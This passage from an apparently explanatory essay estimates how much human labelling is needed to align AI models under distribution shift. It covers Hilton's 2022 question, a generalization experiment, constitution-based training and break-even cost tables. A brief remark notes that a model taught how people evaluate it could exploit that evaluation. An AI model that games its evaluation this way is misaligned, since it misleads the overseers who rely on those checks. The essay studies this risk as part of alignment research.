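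The researchers then used chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. On the original test, 3 million tokens of these chats worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling that test, and they gave better results on a broader assessment.

This is good evidence that a small amount of carefully chosen data can generalize to very different situations. It is weaker evidence against labelling D*, because the scenarios were all of one narrow kind. A random sample of deployment inputs would cover whatever users ask the model to do.

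Written explanations can also influence how a model generalizes from its training data. In a toy experiment by Anthropic, different models first trained on documents that gave different reasons for the same preferences about cheese. They then trained on identical examples of those preferences, and afterwards expressed different values on unfamiliar subjects, including art and transportation. This resembles the choice between the wolf rule and the snow rule, except that people influence the network's prior directly instead of labelling new inputs.

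It is still hard to know when the generalization has worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers training on easier tasks in the hope that good performance carries over to research tasks that people struggle to judge. Developers can validate this approach only if they get better at judging the research tasks, and the paper suggests methods such as debate for doing so. So even if developers buy no labels for training, they may still need people to check answers on D*.

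### Hilton's question about the long run

In 2022, Jacob Hilton, a researcher who later worked at ARC, asked how much human data developers will eventually need to align AI systems. He thought the answer should affect how they organise the work now. If they need a lot, they will have to delegate the work to many people, which means choosing and training them, designing good tools, checking their work, and guarding against anyone who inserts errors on purpose. If they need very little, they can examine every example closely and perhaps involve the public in choosing the examples.

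The money for 5,000 single labels could instead pay three people to judge each of 1,667 inputs. If a network can learn enough from the smaller set, the organisers can have every judgement checked at no extra cost.

Hilton saw several reasons to expect the need for data to shrink. Larger models learn from fewer examples, and high-quality data may matter only in the last rounds of training. A model that already understands people could need very little data to learn that it should do what they intend.

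He also gave reasons for expecting the opposite. Learning by trial and error can take tens or hundreds of millions of attempts, even for simple video games. Teaching a model how people evaluate it could reduce the need for examples, but could also help it exploit the evaluation. As models take on harder and more specialised tasks, people may want to supervise those tasks directly.

In the discussion that followed, one reader suggested aiming for less than a few hundred hours of human feedback, so that safety would add little to the cost of a system. Hilton replied that recent training from human feedback had used thousands of hours. He suspected that developers would not need much data in the end, but he thought that, because people don't want to die, developers could probably afford to spend more than 1 percent of their training costs on alignment.

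| Human time | Ten-minute labels | Wages at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hours | 1,800 | $15,000 |
| 833 hours | 5,000 | $41,667 |
| 3,000 hours | 18,000 | $150,000 |
| 200,000 hours | 1.2 million | $10 million |

The last row shows what 1 percent of a hypothetical $1 billion training budget would buy. By that standard, a large developer could easily afford the 9,500 hours of setup and labelling in the dog example, but they could be too expensive for a small one.

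Another reader objected that data alone cannot determine how a model generalizes. Hilton answered that he was asking only whether the training data favour the right behaviour, and that he did not mean to play down the problem of generalization.

No leading AI company appears to have published how many hours of human judgement its alignment training takes. Kutasov and colleagues describe a process in which models write much of the training material. Claude learns from stories about AI systems that behave well and from documents about its constitution, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants it to have. It also learns from conversations that an earlier version of Claude drafted and revised, and from practice on varied simulated tasks.

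The quality of this material mattered. Misbehaviour rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent when the researchers left out the last step for the advice chats, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better. Small sets are also easier for people to inspect. At 250 words a minute, reading 3 million tokens takes about 150 hours and costs $7,500, compared with 4,250 hours and $212,500 for 85 million.

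Like z, the constitution is a readable text that guides judgements about new cases. But people decided what it should contain, whereas a search over D produces z*. Anthropic also still relies extensively on direct human review to catch alignment problems, according to Hubinger, who now works there.

### The break-even point

Whether test labels are worth buying depends on the errors they prevent. Let p be the share of deployment inputs on which they prevent an error, and let L be the average cost of such an error in dollars. The labels then save an average of pL per input. They pay for themselves if

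L > (setup cost + n × cost per label) / (pN).

This leaves out the computation for each answer, which is about the same with or without test labels. If the labels cost 4.2 cents per input and prevent errors on 2 percent of inputs, they are worth buying when an error costs more than 4.2 cents / 0.02, or about $2.10. They would be worth buying to avoid missing a tumour, which costs far more than that, but not to avoid misnaming a dog in a family album.

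The setup cost and N can change this figure greatly. The table uses the invented budgets from earlier to give the break-even cost of an error when 5,000 labels prevent errors on 2 percent of inputs.

| What the organisers pay for | 10,000 inputs | 1 million inputs | 100 million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test labels only ($41,667) | $210 | $2.10 | 2 cents |
| Labels and the dog setup ($475,000) | $2,400 | $24 | 24 cents |
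| Labels and a search for a library-sized z ($20 million) | $100,000 | $1,000 | $10 |

The top row applies if people can judge D* without a learned text. Ye and Benton distinguish tasks that are too hard for people to judge from tasks that people could judge if there were fewer outputs. For the second kind, developers can skip the search for z* and have people label a sample. Shah described this as a way to add human knowledge to an ordinary network, but noted that people could not use what they could have learned from D.

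The table also assumes that the inputs do not change. If the organisers have to replace the labels every month at 50 cents per input, an error has to cost more than $25, not counting setup.

The value of p depends on three error rates. Suppose the network trained directly on D is wrong on 10 percent of D*, the labellers are wrong on 5 percent, and the distilled network disagrees with the labellers on another 3 percent. The distilled network is then wrong on at most 8 percent, so the labels prevent errors on at least 2 percent. If the direct network were wrong on only 4 percent, the labels could make the results worse, in which case they would not be worth collecting, however serious the errors.

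The photograph experiment by Shankar and colleagues gives a rough idea of p for a mild shift. The networks' accuracy fell by at least 4 percentage points more than people's did. If both had been equally accurate before the shift, and the distilled network had copied people perfectly, p would be at least 4 percent. The break-even cost of an error would then be about $1.05 for ten-minute labels, or 11 cents at the speed at which people labelled in that experiment, not counting their work on the labelling guide.

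Developers usually don't know p before they decide. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the network has learned the snow rule and will fail on 10 percent of inputs, and an 80 percent chance that it will do as well as a distilled network. The labels then prevent errors on 2 percent of inputs on average, so the break-even cost is again $2.10.

But the organisers can first buy 100 random checks for $833, which will almost certainly reveal a failure that affects 10 percent of inputs. If they buy the 5,000 labels only when the checks reveal a failure, they spend $9,167 on average, and the break-even cost falls to 46 cents. Checking first saves little when the checkers themselves need z*. With the dog setup, it lowers the break-even cost only from $24 to $22, because the organisers must pay for the setup before anyone can check an answer.

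The calculation is least favourable to test labels when failures are very rare. Suppose the direct network gives one disastrous answer in a million, and test labels prevent it only if that input is in the sample. A sample of 5,000 has a 0.5 percent chance of including it, so the disaster would have to cost more than $8.3 million for the labels to be worth their cost. Labelling all million inputs by hand would also cost $8.3 million, and would be certain to prevent the disaster if the labellers made no mistakes.
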